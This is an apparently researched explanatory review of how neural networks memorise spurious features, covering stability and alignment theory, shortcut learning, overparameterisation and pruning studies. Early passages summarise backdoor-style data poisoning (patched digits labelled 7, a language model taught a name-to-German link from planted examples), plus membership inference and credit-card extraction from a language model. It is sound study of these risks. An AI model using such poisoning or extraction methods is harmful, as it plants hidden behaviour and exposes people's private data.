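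They found a similar effect in a small digit classifier. Its training data included 500 images of digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with normal images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the classifier labelled 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 normal images of digits from 0 to 4, which resembled the training images with the patch, raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 normal images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

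Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 linked examples alongside 100,000 ordinary ones to learn the association between Michael and German. Too much ordinary data could also weaken the effect, once the average training batch contained less than one linked example. Gemma-3-4b learned the association from about 50,000 linked examples without any ordinary data.

These results seem to conflict with the rare-concept hypothesis, because adding other names made names a common concept but strengthened the effect of "Michael". An important difference is that every example in the smallest Michael dataset had the name, while "JOHN" appeared on one X-ray among many that had no name, so the X-ray dataset contained examples with and without the name from the start.

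In the backdoor experiments, the rare cue is also more useful for predicting the label than an accidental feature would be. If a 3 with a white patch is labelled 7, a network can't predict that label from the digit's shape. But a zero with one of Yang and colleagues' patterns is still labelled zero, so a network could classify it correctly while ignoring the pattern. The number of documents needed for a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how often networks learn names, scanner marks or pink backgrounds by accident.

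### Privacy consequences

A network that has memorised a rare feature can reveal whether a particular example was in its training set. Finding this out is called *membership inference*, and it matters if, for example, everyone in the training set has a certain disease. The simplest method is to guess that an example was in the training set if the network classifies it correctly. This works to some extent because networks make fewer errors on their training data, but they also classify easy new examples correctly.

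Leino and Fredrikson examine how the network reached its answer. Suppose every celebrity wears sunglasses in 10% of all their photographs, but one of them wears sunglasses in 30% of their training photographs. A network may then use sunglasses as evidence for that person. An attacker who can see this can infer that a photograph of the person in sunglasses is more likely to have come from the training set. The pink background is a stronger clue of the same kind. Leino and Fredrikson argue that identifying even one person with high confidence is a breach of privacy, so an attack can do harm even if its average accuracy is low. They also found that good performance on new data does not prevent such attacks.

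Yang and colleagues used a different attack, which needs only the network's output probabilities and whether its answer is correct. When few images had the added pattern, the attack was generally more accurate on training images with the pattern than on other images. In some cases, the pattern made images easier to identify even though adding it to test images did not reduce the network's accuracy. A rare feature can therefore affect privacy before it causes visible errors.

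The grey-box M score also points to the risk that someone could learn a private label. An attacker who knows a patient's name could add it to a set of X-rays and see which diagnosis becomes more likely. Hartley and colleagues report the label this method predicts for each of their test networks. The average effect on chest X-rays was as small as 0.007, so such a guess would often be unreliable.

The risk is better established for text, because a language model can output the memorised information itself. Carlini and colleagues used a search method based on exposure to recover credit card numbers from a language model trained on publicly available emails from the energy company Enron.

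## Why a network memorises a feature unrelated to the label

A patient's name on an X-ray carries no information about anyone else's diagnosis, so it isn't obvious why training would give it any weight. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) offers an explanation for a class of simple models. In the paper's setting, the spurious part of each input is pure noise, yet the trained model can partly recover a training example's label from that noise alone.

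### Images with a border of noise

Each input *x* has a core part *c*, which determines the label *y*, and a spurious part *s*, which is independent of both. In the image experiments, *c* is a picture of, for example, a cat, and *s* is a border of random pixels around it, different for each training picture. After training, the researchers black out the picture and give the model only the border. The *spurious accuracy* is the share of these borders for which the model gives the original picture's label.

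No model could do better than guessing on a border from a new picture, so any accuracy above chance on borders from the training set has to come from memorisation. This corresponds to every X-ray having a different patient's name on it.

The models have the form *f*(*x*) = φ(*x*)·θ, where φ is a fixed function that turns the input into a long list of numbers. Training adjusts only the weights θ. The labels are numbers, such as +1 for a cat and −1 for a ship. There are more weights than training examples, so the model can fit every label exactly. Among all exact fits, gradient descent on squared error reaches the one whose weights are closest to their starting values.

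### Stability

Let *f*₋ᵢ be the model after training on everything except example *i*. Bombari and Mondelli define the *stability* of the model with respect to example *i* as the change in its output on some input *q* when that example joins the training set:

*S*ᵢ(*q*) = *f*(*q*) − *f*₋ᵢ(*q*)

Despite the name, a large stability value means that the model is unstable. On training example *i*, *f* predicts the label exactly, so *S*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ − *f*₋ᵢ(*x*ᵢ). This is the error of the held-out prediction, the regression counterpart of self-influence. If the label is 1 and the held-out prediction is 0.8, the stability is 0.2. The average squared stability over examples is the test error *R* of a model trained on one fewer example.

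### Feature alignment

We next find how much the same training example changes the output on its border alone. Both models fit the other training examples exactly, so adding example *i* must leave the outputs on those examples unchanged. The weights can therefore change only in directions orthogonal to the other examples' features. Let φ⊥(*x*ᵢ) be the component of φ(*x*ᵢ) orthogonal to all of those features. Gradient descent makes the smallest weight change that fits the new label, and that change is along φ⊥(*x*ᵢ).

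The *feature alignment* measures how far another input *q* points in that direction:

*A* = φ(*q*)·φ⊥(*x*ᵢ) / ‖φ⊥(*x*ᵢ)‖²

The alignment of a training example with itself is 1. For any other input, the change in output is the alignment times the stability on the training example:

*S*ᵢ(*q*) = *A* × *S*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

If the border alone has an alignment of 0.5 with the full picture, and adding the picture to the training set raises the network's output on the picture from 0.8 to 1, the output on the border alone rises by half as much, 0.1.

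### The covariance bound

Write *q*ᵢ for the border of training picture *i* without the picture. Its output is now a sum of two terms:

*f*(*q*ᵢ) = *f*₋ᵢ(*q*ᵢ) + *A* × (*y*ᵢ − *f*₋ᵢ(*x*ᵢ))

The first term comes from a model that never trained on picture *i*, looking at a border that doesn't depend on the label, so it is unrelated to *y*ᵢ. Only the second term contains information about the label. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, for two kinds of model, *A* is almost the same for every training example when the inputs have many dimensions. Treating it as a constant gives

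Cov(*f*(*q*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) = *A* × Cov(*S*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ≤ *A* × √*R* × √Var(*y*)

With an alignment of 0.5, a test error of 0.04 and a label variance of 1, the covariance is at most 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. Cutting the test error to 0.01 halves this bound to 0.05.

The covariance can be below the bound, because it depends on the kind of error as well as its size. If held-out predictions are always 0.8 times the true label, the test error is 0.04, the stability is always 0.2 times the label, and the covariance reaches the full 0.1. If held-out predictions are instead right on average, with random errors of variance 0.04 unrelated to the label, the test error is the same but the covariance is zero. The network associates the border with the label when the core part leaves some of the label unexplained.

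How much a covariance of 0.1 reveals about the label depends on how much the output on the border varies for other reasons. In the first case above, the border moves the output by 0.1 towards the right label, +1 or −1. If the unrelated variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign of the output matches the label 58% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it matches 84% of the time.

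### The activation function

Both kinds of model are simplified two-layer networks. In the *random features* model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer trains. The *neural tangent kernel* model treats the network's output as linear in its weights around their starting values. In both, the alignment depends on the activation function and on ν, the share of the input that is noise.

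To describe an activation function's shape, Bombari and Mondelli write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The degree-1 polynomial is a straight line, the degree-2 one is a parabola, and higher degrees have more bends. Let *w*ₖ be the squared coefficient of degree *k* as a share of the total, leaving out the constant term. For random features, the alignment is at most 1 and, in high dimensions, at least about

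*w*₂ν² + *w*₃ν³ + *w*₄ν⁴ + …

For the tangent kernel, the alignment has an exact limit:

*A* = ν × (*v*₁ν + *v*₂ν² + *v*₃ν³ + …)

where *v*ₖ are the same shares for the slope of the activation function. High powers of ν are tiny because ν is below 1. When half of the input is noise and the slope has only a degree-1 term besides its constant, *A* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If that term has degree 7 instead, *A* is 0.5 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.004. A function with many bends gives very different values for the full picture and the border alone, so training on one has little effect on the other.

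Bombari and Mondelli tested these predictions on random features with synthetic data. Test accuracy stayed the same when they changed the activation function or the share of noise, but spurious accuracy rose with more noise and when the activation function put more weight on low degrees. Since test accuracy did not change, this is good evidence that alignment has its own effect.

They found similar effects on real images surrounded by a border of noise. The border was 10 pixels wide for MNIST digits, filling about two-thirds of the input, and 8 pixels wide for CIFAR-10 photographs, filling just over half. Tangent-kernel models learned to tell 1s from 7s, or cats from ships. With more training images, test accuracy rose and spurious accuracy fell. Activation functions with more weight on high degrees also lowered spurious accuracy.

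### The jump at zero frequency

Each border occurs once in those experiments. In their image experiments, Yang and colleagues put the same pattern on one or more images of a single class, and they devised a linear model to study how the effect depends on the pattern's frequency. In the model, positive examples have the core feature +*c*, negative examples have −*c*, and both have random noise. A share ρ of the positive examples also contains the pattern, in separate coordinates with noise of variance σ². Yang and colleagues ask how much adding the pattern raises the output of the best linear fit.

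Suppose the core feature and the pattern both have size 1, and the noise on the core feature has variance 1. Without the pattern, the best fit gives an average positive example an output of 0.5 instead of 1, because a larger weight on the core feature would also amplify its noise. The pattern can supply the missing 0.5. Solving the equations for this case, the pattern raises the output by

*D* = ρ / (4σ² + ρ(2 − 1.5ρ))

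| Share of positive examples with the pattern | Rise in output, σ² = 1 | Rise in output, σ² = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.53 |

The effect grows slowly with frequency when the pattern is no stronger than its noise. But when the squared strength of the pattern is 1,000 times the variance of its noise, half of the possible rise has happened by the time 0.2% of the positive examples contain the pattern. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at zero, although the curve is steep but continuous as long as there is some noise. With no noise, the output jumps from 0 to about 0.5 as soon as ρ is above zero. A scanner mark that always looks the same, in a corner that is otherwise always black, would come close to this case.

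The jump also occurs only if the core feature is noisy. If the core feature predicted every label exactly, it would already produce the full output, so the pattern's weight would be zero. This matches the covariance bound, which is zero when held-out predictions have no error.

Yang and colleagues do not claim that the analysis extends to neural networks. It also assumes unlimited data in which a fixed share of examples has the pattern, so it can't directly explain why a network might learn a pattern from one image in 60,000. In a linear model, the pattern raises every output by the same amount, whereas in a network it can change some predictions much more than others. The ratio of pattern strength to noise is important in the linear model, and one of the remedies covered later is based on lowering this ratio.

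### Correlated features and a penalty on large weights

In a later paper, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli study a spurious feature that is correlated with the core feature, as blue backgrounds are with boats. They replace the boat in a new picture with an unrelated object and keep the background. They measure reliance on the background as the covariance between the model's output on this edited picture and the original picture's label.

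If the two features are uncorrelated, this covariance is zero, even though the border-only covariance in the 2024 paper can be positive. The 2024 queries reuse the noise from training examples, so they measure what the model has memorised about individual examples. The 2025 queries use backgrounds from new examples and therefore measure a correlation the model has learned across many examples.

For linear regression with more examples than input dimensions, the average reliance is zero if training doesn't penalise large weights. Penalising the sum of squared weights (*ridge regularisation*) makes it nonzero. Suppose the core and spurious features both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the label is the core feature plus random error, and data are plentiful. With no penalty, the weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With a penalty of 0.1, they become 0.725 and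 0.225, since splitting the weight between two similar features reduces the sum of squares. Reliance is then 0.225 × 0.9, or about 0.20. It rises to 0.25 at a penalty of 1 and falls to 0.07 at a penalty of 10, where all the weights are small. Given enough data, the penalty with the lowest test loss is in the range where reliance still rises with the penalty.

A model with far more weights than examples can rely on the spurious feature even when it is trained without an explicit regularisation penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide random features model gives almost the same outputs as linear regression with an extra ridge penalty, whose size depends on how curved the activation function is. In one experiment, the tanh activation function acted like a penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious feature. An almost linear activation function acted like a penalty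 of about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

They also tested a link to simplicity bias on CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks. The pixels of a simple background vary mostly in a few directions, such as from light to dark. When the researchers evened out this variation, which made the backgrounds harder to learn, the models relied on them less.

### Feature contamination

Networks can also learn features unrelated to the label without memorising any example. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Contamination* for a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In their setup, each training step uses new examples, so there is no fixed training set to memorise, and the background features are independent of the label, so there is no spurious correlation.

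A network memorises a feature unrelated to the label because each hidden unit trains only on the inputs that activate it. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and background brightness averages 0.5 for both. Early in training, a unit that supports the answer "waterbird" comes to respond to 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds. Waterbirds push its brightness weight up by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and landbirds push it down by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The net push is 0.2 upwards, although brightness doesn't help tell the birds apart. A linear unit would respond to every input, so the two pushes would cancel. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks learn almost nothing about the background in this setting.

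Units that support "landbird" gain a positive brightness weight in the same way, so the background need not favour either answer. These weights do harm when the background changes. The theorem assumes that background features are positive in training and negative in testing. The change lowers the input to every contaminated unit, and a unit that becomes inactive no longer passes on what it detected about the bird. The network's loss is then close to zero on data like the training set but stays high on the changed data.

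The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, which is fairly robust to changes in the data. The copies performed about as well as CLIP on familiar data, but closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP on changed versions of ImageNet. Contamination could explain this, but the copies also trained on a much narrower range of images than CLIP did, and matching CLIP on those images doesn't guarantee matching it elsewhere. In a more specific test, Zhang and colleagues put red borders unrelated to the label around CIFAR-10 pictures. Visualisations of what a ResNet had learned showed clear differences in colour.

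### Networks that learn their own features

The formula that multiplies stability by alignment requires a fixed φ, but ordinary networks change their features during training. Bombari and Mondelli therefore repeated the border test on fully connected networks, a small convolutional network and two ResNets, using all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Spurious accuracy again fell as the training set grew and test accuracy rose. This supports the general link between memorising noise and errors on new examples, but not the exact formula, because nobody has calculated the alignment for these networks. The larger training sets may also have changed the alignment.

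Other theory covers networks that learn features, usually with two layers and inputs made of a signal plus random noise. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) summarises the pattern. If the signal is strong relative to the noise, the network learns the signal first and does well on new data, even if it memorises some noise. If the signal is weak, the network uses the noise to fit the training labels before it finds the signal. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) gives a condition for the second outcome in ordinary training. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the network memorises noise in this way when *n* × SNR^*q* is below 1, where *n* is the number of examples, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and *q* is a constant of the model. If SNR is 0.1 and *q* is 3, this happens with fewer than about 1,000 examples, so more data helps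 here too.

This doesn't hold for every kind of training. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, ran a natural version of the border test on self-supervised models, which learn without labels by giving similar representations to different crops of the same photograph. They took a crop of only the background of a training photograph, such as the water around a black swan, and found other photographs with similar representations. They used the most common label among these as the model's guess. To separate memorisation from ordinary correlation, they compared the result with that of a second model that had not trained on the photograph.

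For VICReg, one of these training methods, only the model that had trained on the photograph led to the right label in over 15% of cases. Only the other model did in under 5%, which suggests how often such differences arise by chance. Among each model's most confident fifth of guesses, the difference in accuracy was over 30 percentage points for VICReg and 8.9 for an ordinary classifier. This difference stayed about the same when the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 images, although a standard measure of overfitting fell by more than half. One likely reason for the larger difference with VICReg is that self-supervised training directly rewards a model for linking an object to the background in the same photograph, while a classifier doesn't need that link if it can recognise the object.

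Fine-tuned vision-language models also retain irrelevant details. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) printed random names and user numbers on half of the images used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL to answer questions about pictures. The models did not reveal this information when asked, but simple classifiers applied to their internal representations could distinguish names in the fine-tuning images from new names.

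Ju and colleagues attribute this to chance correlations within training batches. In a batch of 32 examples, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative, so a name may seem to predict an answer for one step. Consistent with this, the names changed the training gradients more when batches were smaller. But the border experiments suggest that these correlations aren't necessary, since Bombari and Mondelli's theory describes an exact fit to the whole training set. There were also only five names, each on about a tenth of the images, and a model can recognise a familiar name without associating it with an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models would learn a link between a rare name and a label.

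## How memorising the exceptions keeps a shortcut in place

Memorising a rare spurious feature, such as a patient's name, is harmful in itself. When the spurious feature is common, the harm comes from memorising the exceptions, which removes the training errors that would otherwise correct the shortcut.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training pictures of birds have the usual background. A network that looks only at the background gets those 900 right and the other 100 wrong. The 100 errors keep the training loss up. The network could reduce the loss by learning the shape of the bird, or by learning, for each of the 100 pictures, some detail that no other picture contains. Bayat and colleagues call the second option a loophole. Once the network has memorised these details, training accuracy reaches 100%, the loss falls almost to zero, and further training changes very little.

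Suppose that backgrounds and birds are unrelated in new pictures. The background then gives the right answer half the time and the memorised details don't recur, so accuracy is about 50%. If the new pictures had the same proportions as the training set, accuracy would be about 90%, and an ordinary test would show only a mild problem.

### Why the shortcut is the cheaper solution

Gradient descent could still have found a solution that uses the bird's shape. For a linear classifier, the preference for small weights described earlier explains why it instead finds one that uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. Suppose each of the 1,000 pictures has a core feature of size 1, a spurious feature of size 5, and 10,000 random noise values with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier must reach a margin of at least 1 on every picture.

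A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so the sum of its squared weights is 1. If it uses the spurious feature instead, a weight of 0.2 is enough for the 900 majority pictures and contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum. The 100 exceptions then have a margin of −1, so each needs a correction of 2 to reach 1. The squared length of a picture's noise pattern is about 10,000. Adding 2/10,000 of that pattern to the weights supplies the correction and increases the sum by 2²/10,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04 for all 100 exceptions. The total is 0.08, compared with 1 for the core feature.

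The solution with the lowest total penalty is a mixture, in which the spurious feature contributes about 0.54 to the output and the core feature about 0.05. This mixture still gets more than 99% of new exceptions wrong. With only 100 noise values per picture, the penalty for each correction would be 100 times as large. The shortcut and corrections together would then have a penalty of about 4, and using the core feature instead would have a lower one.

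In the two-weight example, the small remaining gradient eventually made the shortcut fade. Here, more training doesn't help, because the max-margin classifier also relies on the shortcut.

### The theorem and its conditions

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression with a small penalty λ on squared weights. Each input has a core feature, a spurious feature of strength γ, and *d* noise values with standard deviation σ. The theorem assumes that:

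- The number of training examples *n* grows without limit.
- λ shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than 1/√*n*.
- The spurious feature matches the label in more than 50.1% of the training examples.

Under these conditions, the classifier gets every training example right. Its predictions on new examples depend on the noise level σ. If σ shrinks to zero, the classifier relies on the core feature alone, and its accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. The classifier instead predicts the label indicated by the spurious feature on almost every new example if σ stays above zero, *d* is much larger than ln *n*, and γ is much larger than σ√(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of majority examples.

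Without noise, all exceptions look the same to the classifier apart from their sign, and their margin is the core contribution minus the spurious contribution. Once this margin is positive for the exceptions in the training set, it is positive for every future exception. With noise, the margin of a training exception has an extra term from its own memorised pattern. That term can make the margin positive even while the core contribution is smaller than the spurious one. A new exception doesn't have this term, so it can still be misclassified.

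Simulations with γ = 5 and 90% majority examples behaved like the two-weight example. The model moved from the spurious feature to the core feature without noise, but with noise it fitted the exceptions and kept using the shortcut. Adding a second spurious feature split the exceptions into smaller groups, and accuracy on the smallest group was no better than guessing.

The conditions stated by Bayat and colleagues are probably too weak. They require only that *d* be much larger than ln *n*, but the last step of their proof uses a theorem by Puli and colleagues in which *d* has to grow with the number of exceptions. For 1,000 examples, ln *n* is about 7, but even 50 noise values would be too few to correct 100 exceptions separately. It is safer to read the result as requiring the stricter conditions.

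The proof also assumes that the core feature never indicates the wrong label. In real photographs, some birds are blurred, half hidden or hard to identify, and this affects what happens when a model can't memorise.

### Self-influence in the Waterbirds groups

If networks fit the exceptions by memorising them, those examples should have high self-influence. Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence for every Waterbirds training picture with TRAK, which uses saved copies of the network to approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Under ERM, the minority groups had higher scores for both kinds of bird.

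They then repeated the measurement on networks trained with two of the remedies described later. Memorisation-aware training, their own method, lowered scores overall and made them similar for the majority and minority groups. Training that focuses on the group with the highest loss also lowered scores somewhat, especially for waterbirds on land. Both methods improve worst-group accuracy, so less memorisation went with better accuracy on the exceptions.

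This fits the loophole argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation. A network that relies on the background will misclassify a picture of a waterbird on land unless it has trained on that picture, so the picture's self-influence is high whenever the network fits it. High scores therefore follow from reliance on the shortcut and don't show that memorisation maintains it. To test that, researchers have to change how much a model can memorise and see whether it still uses the shortcut.

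### Larger models and worst-group accuracy

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from too small to fit the training set to far larger than needed to fit it. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained only a logistic regression, using up to 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. They also used synthetic data with 3,000 examples.

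Most of the models were trained with *reweighting*, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. All four groups then have the same total weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | Below 40% | Below 50% |
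| Waterbirds | 73.4% | At most 57.6% | About 56% |
| Synthetic | 71.5% | About 45% | Below 52% |

Under reweighting, larger models had better average accuracy but did much worse on the worst group. On CelebA, the best small model got 12.4% of the worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. The large models made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong in testing.

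Sagawa and colleagues used the synthetic data to test why larger models did worse. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, the large models became the best on every measure. The same happened when they kept the spurious feature but made the groups equal in size. Larger models did worse only when exceptions were scarce and the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature.

Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In the example of the 1,000 pictures, if the core feature is noisy enough to point to the wrong label in 16% of them, a model that uses it has to memorise at least 160 pictures to fit them all, while a model that uses the background has to memorise only the 100 exceptions. If there were 300 exceptions, using the core feature would require less memorising.

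Sagawa and colleagues proved this for a linear model with added noise coordinates, again by comparing squared weights. The sum of squared weights needed to fit the training data grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core feature. With enough noise coordinates, the error on the worst group is at least two thirds. With none, a reweighted model can keep it below a quarter. The proof assumes that the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data, a far larger share than in any of the standard datasets, though the simulations show the effect at 90%.

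The core feature is at a disadvantage for a different reason in each theory. In Bayat and colleagues' theory, it is accurate but small, so the model needs a large weight to use it. In Sagawa and colleagues' theory, it is noisy, so a model that relies on it has more examples left to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that real core features may be at a disadvantage for some other reason, such as needing a more complex function.

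### Shortcuts in models that can't memorise

The last column of the table fits poorly with the loophole argument. Under ordinary training (ERM), worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, including sizes too small to memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues also kept large models from reaching zero training error by strongly penalising large weights, which raised worst-group accuracy for reweighted models but did not help ERM models. If memorisation alone kept the shortcut in place, preventing it should have been enough to remove the shortcut.

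In the example of the 1,000 pictures, reweighting stops a model from relying on the background only if the model can't memorise. Suppose first that it can't, and has to rely on either the background or the noisy core feature. The background gives 100 errors and the core feature gives 160, so ERM selects the background and the model gets the exceptions wrong. Reweighting gives the exceptions half of the total weight, which raises the background's weighted error to 50% and leaves the core feature's at 16%, so the model switches to the core feature. If the model can also memorise, it can fit every picture with either feature, so the weights no longer matter and it goes back to the background.

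Preventing memorisation works by itself when the core feature can explain every label, as in the theorem of Bayat and colleagues. When it can't, the exceptions must also have enough weight in the loss. For reweighted models on real images, memorisation seems to be what keeps the shortcut in place. For models trained with ERM, the rarity of the exceptions may be enough to keep it there.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested their explanation by removing majority examples until the groups were equal. This makes the background less useful to a model, because relying on it now gives the wrong answer for half of the pictures and leaves a larger share of them to memorise. Larger models then did better on the worst group as well as on average, even though the removal had cut over 95% of the training data on CelebA and Waterbirds.

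### Model size and rare features

Yang and colleagues found that more parameters did not always strengthen rare correlations, a result they present as contrary to this work. Within a family of networks, size made little difference to how strongly a network associated the pattern with its class. Three fully connected networks with between 204,000 and 932,000 parameters had similar spurious scores, as did three ResNets with between 270,000 and 1.7 million.

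They suggest that the difference may come from the kind of correlation, which seems right. The rare pattern appeared in only one class, so it had no exceptions, and a larger network's greater capacity to memorise exceptions would make no difference.

The results of Yang and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues may not conflict much. Yang and colleagues used ordinary training, under which Sagawa and colleagues also found that model size hardly affected worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger size was harmful when reweighting had led small models to use the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* draws the same distinction.

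### Zeroing a few channels

A network that memorises its exceptions may do so in a small part of its weights. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a part in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with ERM. It set to zero the one, two or three channels (convolutional filters) with the largest weights, or with the largest loss gradient for a particular group, and measured how much training accuracy changed.

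Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points for the minority groups and by at most 2.15 points for the majority groups. On CelebA, zeroing up to three channels changed training accuracy by 9.2 to 10.2 points for blond men and by 0.2 to 5.3 points for the other groups. Chenyu You and colleagues conclude that a few "critical neurons" memorise the minority examples, while the whole network helps fit the majority.

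The starting accuracies make this harder to interpret. In training, the network correctly classified 97.34% of landbirds on land and 97.63% of waterbirds on water, but only 69.64% of waterbirds on land and 47.83% of landbirds on water. It misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water, so it can't have memorised the labels of those it got wrong. Accuracy on new pictures was 12 to 13 points lower in each minority group, a rough guide to how much of the training accuracy could come from memorisation.

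Small shifts in the network's scores also change accuracy more when it is near 50%. Suppose the scores for the correct answer follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group, and zeroing a few channels lowers every score by 0.3 standard deviations. Training accuracy would fall by 11.7 points for landbirds on water, by 11.2 for waterbirds on land, and by between 2 and 3 for the majority groups. These drops are very close to the largest changes that You and colleagues report, and the calculation does not assume that any channel has a special role in memorisation.

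The percentages also don't show how many pictures are involved. A change of 11.96 points among the 184 landbirds on water is 22 pictures. A change of 2.15 points in a majority group is about 23 pictures if the group is waterbirds on water, or 75 if it is landbirds on land. Zeroing channels therefore affected at least as many majority pictures as minority ones.

The comparison with test accuracy is better evidence for memorisation. The network's confidence was just as low on minority pictures in the test set, so a general disturbance should have changed its accuracy on them by a similar amount. The table gives the size of the change, in percentage points, when You and colleagues zeroed the channels with the largest weights.

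| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, the change in training accuracy grows with each channel removed while test accuracy barely changes, which is what memorisation would produce. But the largest change is six pictures out of 56. For landbirds on water, the change in training accuracy shrinks as more channels are removed, and with three removed it is smaller than the change in test accuracy.

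These are absolute values, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. You et al. give signs only for two related experiments, in which they replaced the selected channels with small random weights or added random noise to them. Training accuracy fell for both minority groups in all 12 settings, while accuracy for the majority groups rose in some and fell in others. The changes in the minority groups are therefore unlikely to be chance fluctuations around zero, but there are no signed test results for comparison.

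The study has no control with randomly chosen channels, and adding one would help most. Its runs with random weights and random noise both disturb the same selected channels. Channels with very large weights or gradients probably matter for many predictions, so a fair comparison would zero random channels with weights of similar size. It would also compare minority pictures with majority pictures that the network was equally unsure about. Until someone makes these comparisons, the results are only suggestive evidence that exceptions have their own small set of channels.

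### Fine-tuning against a pruned copy

You et al. also tried to interfere with memorisation during training. They trained a network with ERM for 40 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 20 more. At the start of each fine-tuning epoch, they copied the network and zeroed the 0.01% of channels in the copy with the largest weights or gradients. They showed the network and the copy differently cropped or rotated versions of the same picture. One part of the loss encouraged the two to produce similar internal representations of the same picture and different ones for different pictures. Another part was the squared error on the labels.

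The idea is that a network that must match a copy of itself without the critical channels can't rely on those channels to fit the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy rose in every case. The researchers zeroed individual neurons in ViT-Small, a small vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | ERM | Fine-tuned, largest gradients zeroed | Fine-tuned, largest weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
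| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The gains are large but depend heavily on the settings. On Waterbirds, starting the fine-tuning after 30 epochs instead of 40 reduced worst-group accuracy from 80.9% to 65.9%. Fine-tuning for 10 epochs instead of 20 reduced it to 55.0%, below the ERM baseline. Replacing squared error with the usual cross-entropy loss gave 71.3%. Choosing the final network also required group labels for the validation pictures, because the choice was based on worst-group accuracy.

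It is also unclear which part of the method weakens the shortcut. Fine-tuning adds a new loss that compares altered versions of pictures, and this loss could encourage better features with or without pruning. None of the reported variants used an unpruned copy or one with random channels removed. The experiment shows that this kind of fine-tuning can weaken a shortcut, but it is only weak evidence that it does so by preventing memorisation.

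### The case for memorising rare examples

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* argues that accurate models often need to memorise, even though memorisation has looked like a fault so far. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subtypes. A few are common, and many others are so rare that a training set has one example of each, or none. The unusual bobsled mentioned earlier might be an antique wooden sled among many pictures of ordinary racing sleds.

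When an exceptional picture appears only once in the training data, a learning algorithm cannot distinguish between a labelling mistake, an oddity that will never recur, and the only example of a subtype that will turn up in new data. Ignoring the label is harmless in the first two cases, but in the third it can cause errors on new pictures of that subtype. If the data have a long tail of rare subtypes, the third case is common enough that the best policy is to fit all such labels, including some wrong ones.

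How much accuracy a model loses by not fitting these examples depends on how frequent their subtypes are. Suppose that 2,000 photographs in a training set of 10,000 are each the only example of their subtype, and that each of these subtypes makes up 1 in 10,000 new photographs on average. Together, the subtypes account for 20% of new photographs. A model that doesn't fit them and guesses between two labels gets half of these wrong, so its overall accuracy is 10 points lower than if it got them all right. Feldman proved that each once-seen example whose label a model fails to fit raises expected error by at least the average frequency of such subtypes. When the tail is long, that frequency is of the order of 1/*n* for *n* training examples. When the tail is short and most single examples are oddities, it can be far smaller, and a model can then ignore them with little loss of accuracy.

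Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, described earlier, supports the view that memorised images are useful. Removing the most memorised images lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than removing random ones, but if memorised images were useless, removing them should have lowered it by less. They also found that much of the benefit came from pairs in which a test image closely resembled one memorised training image.

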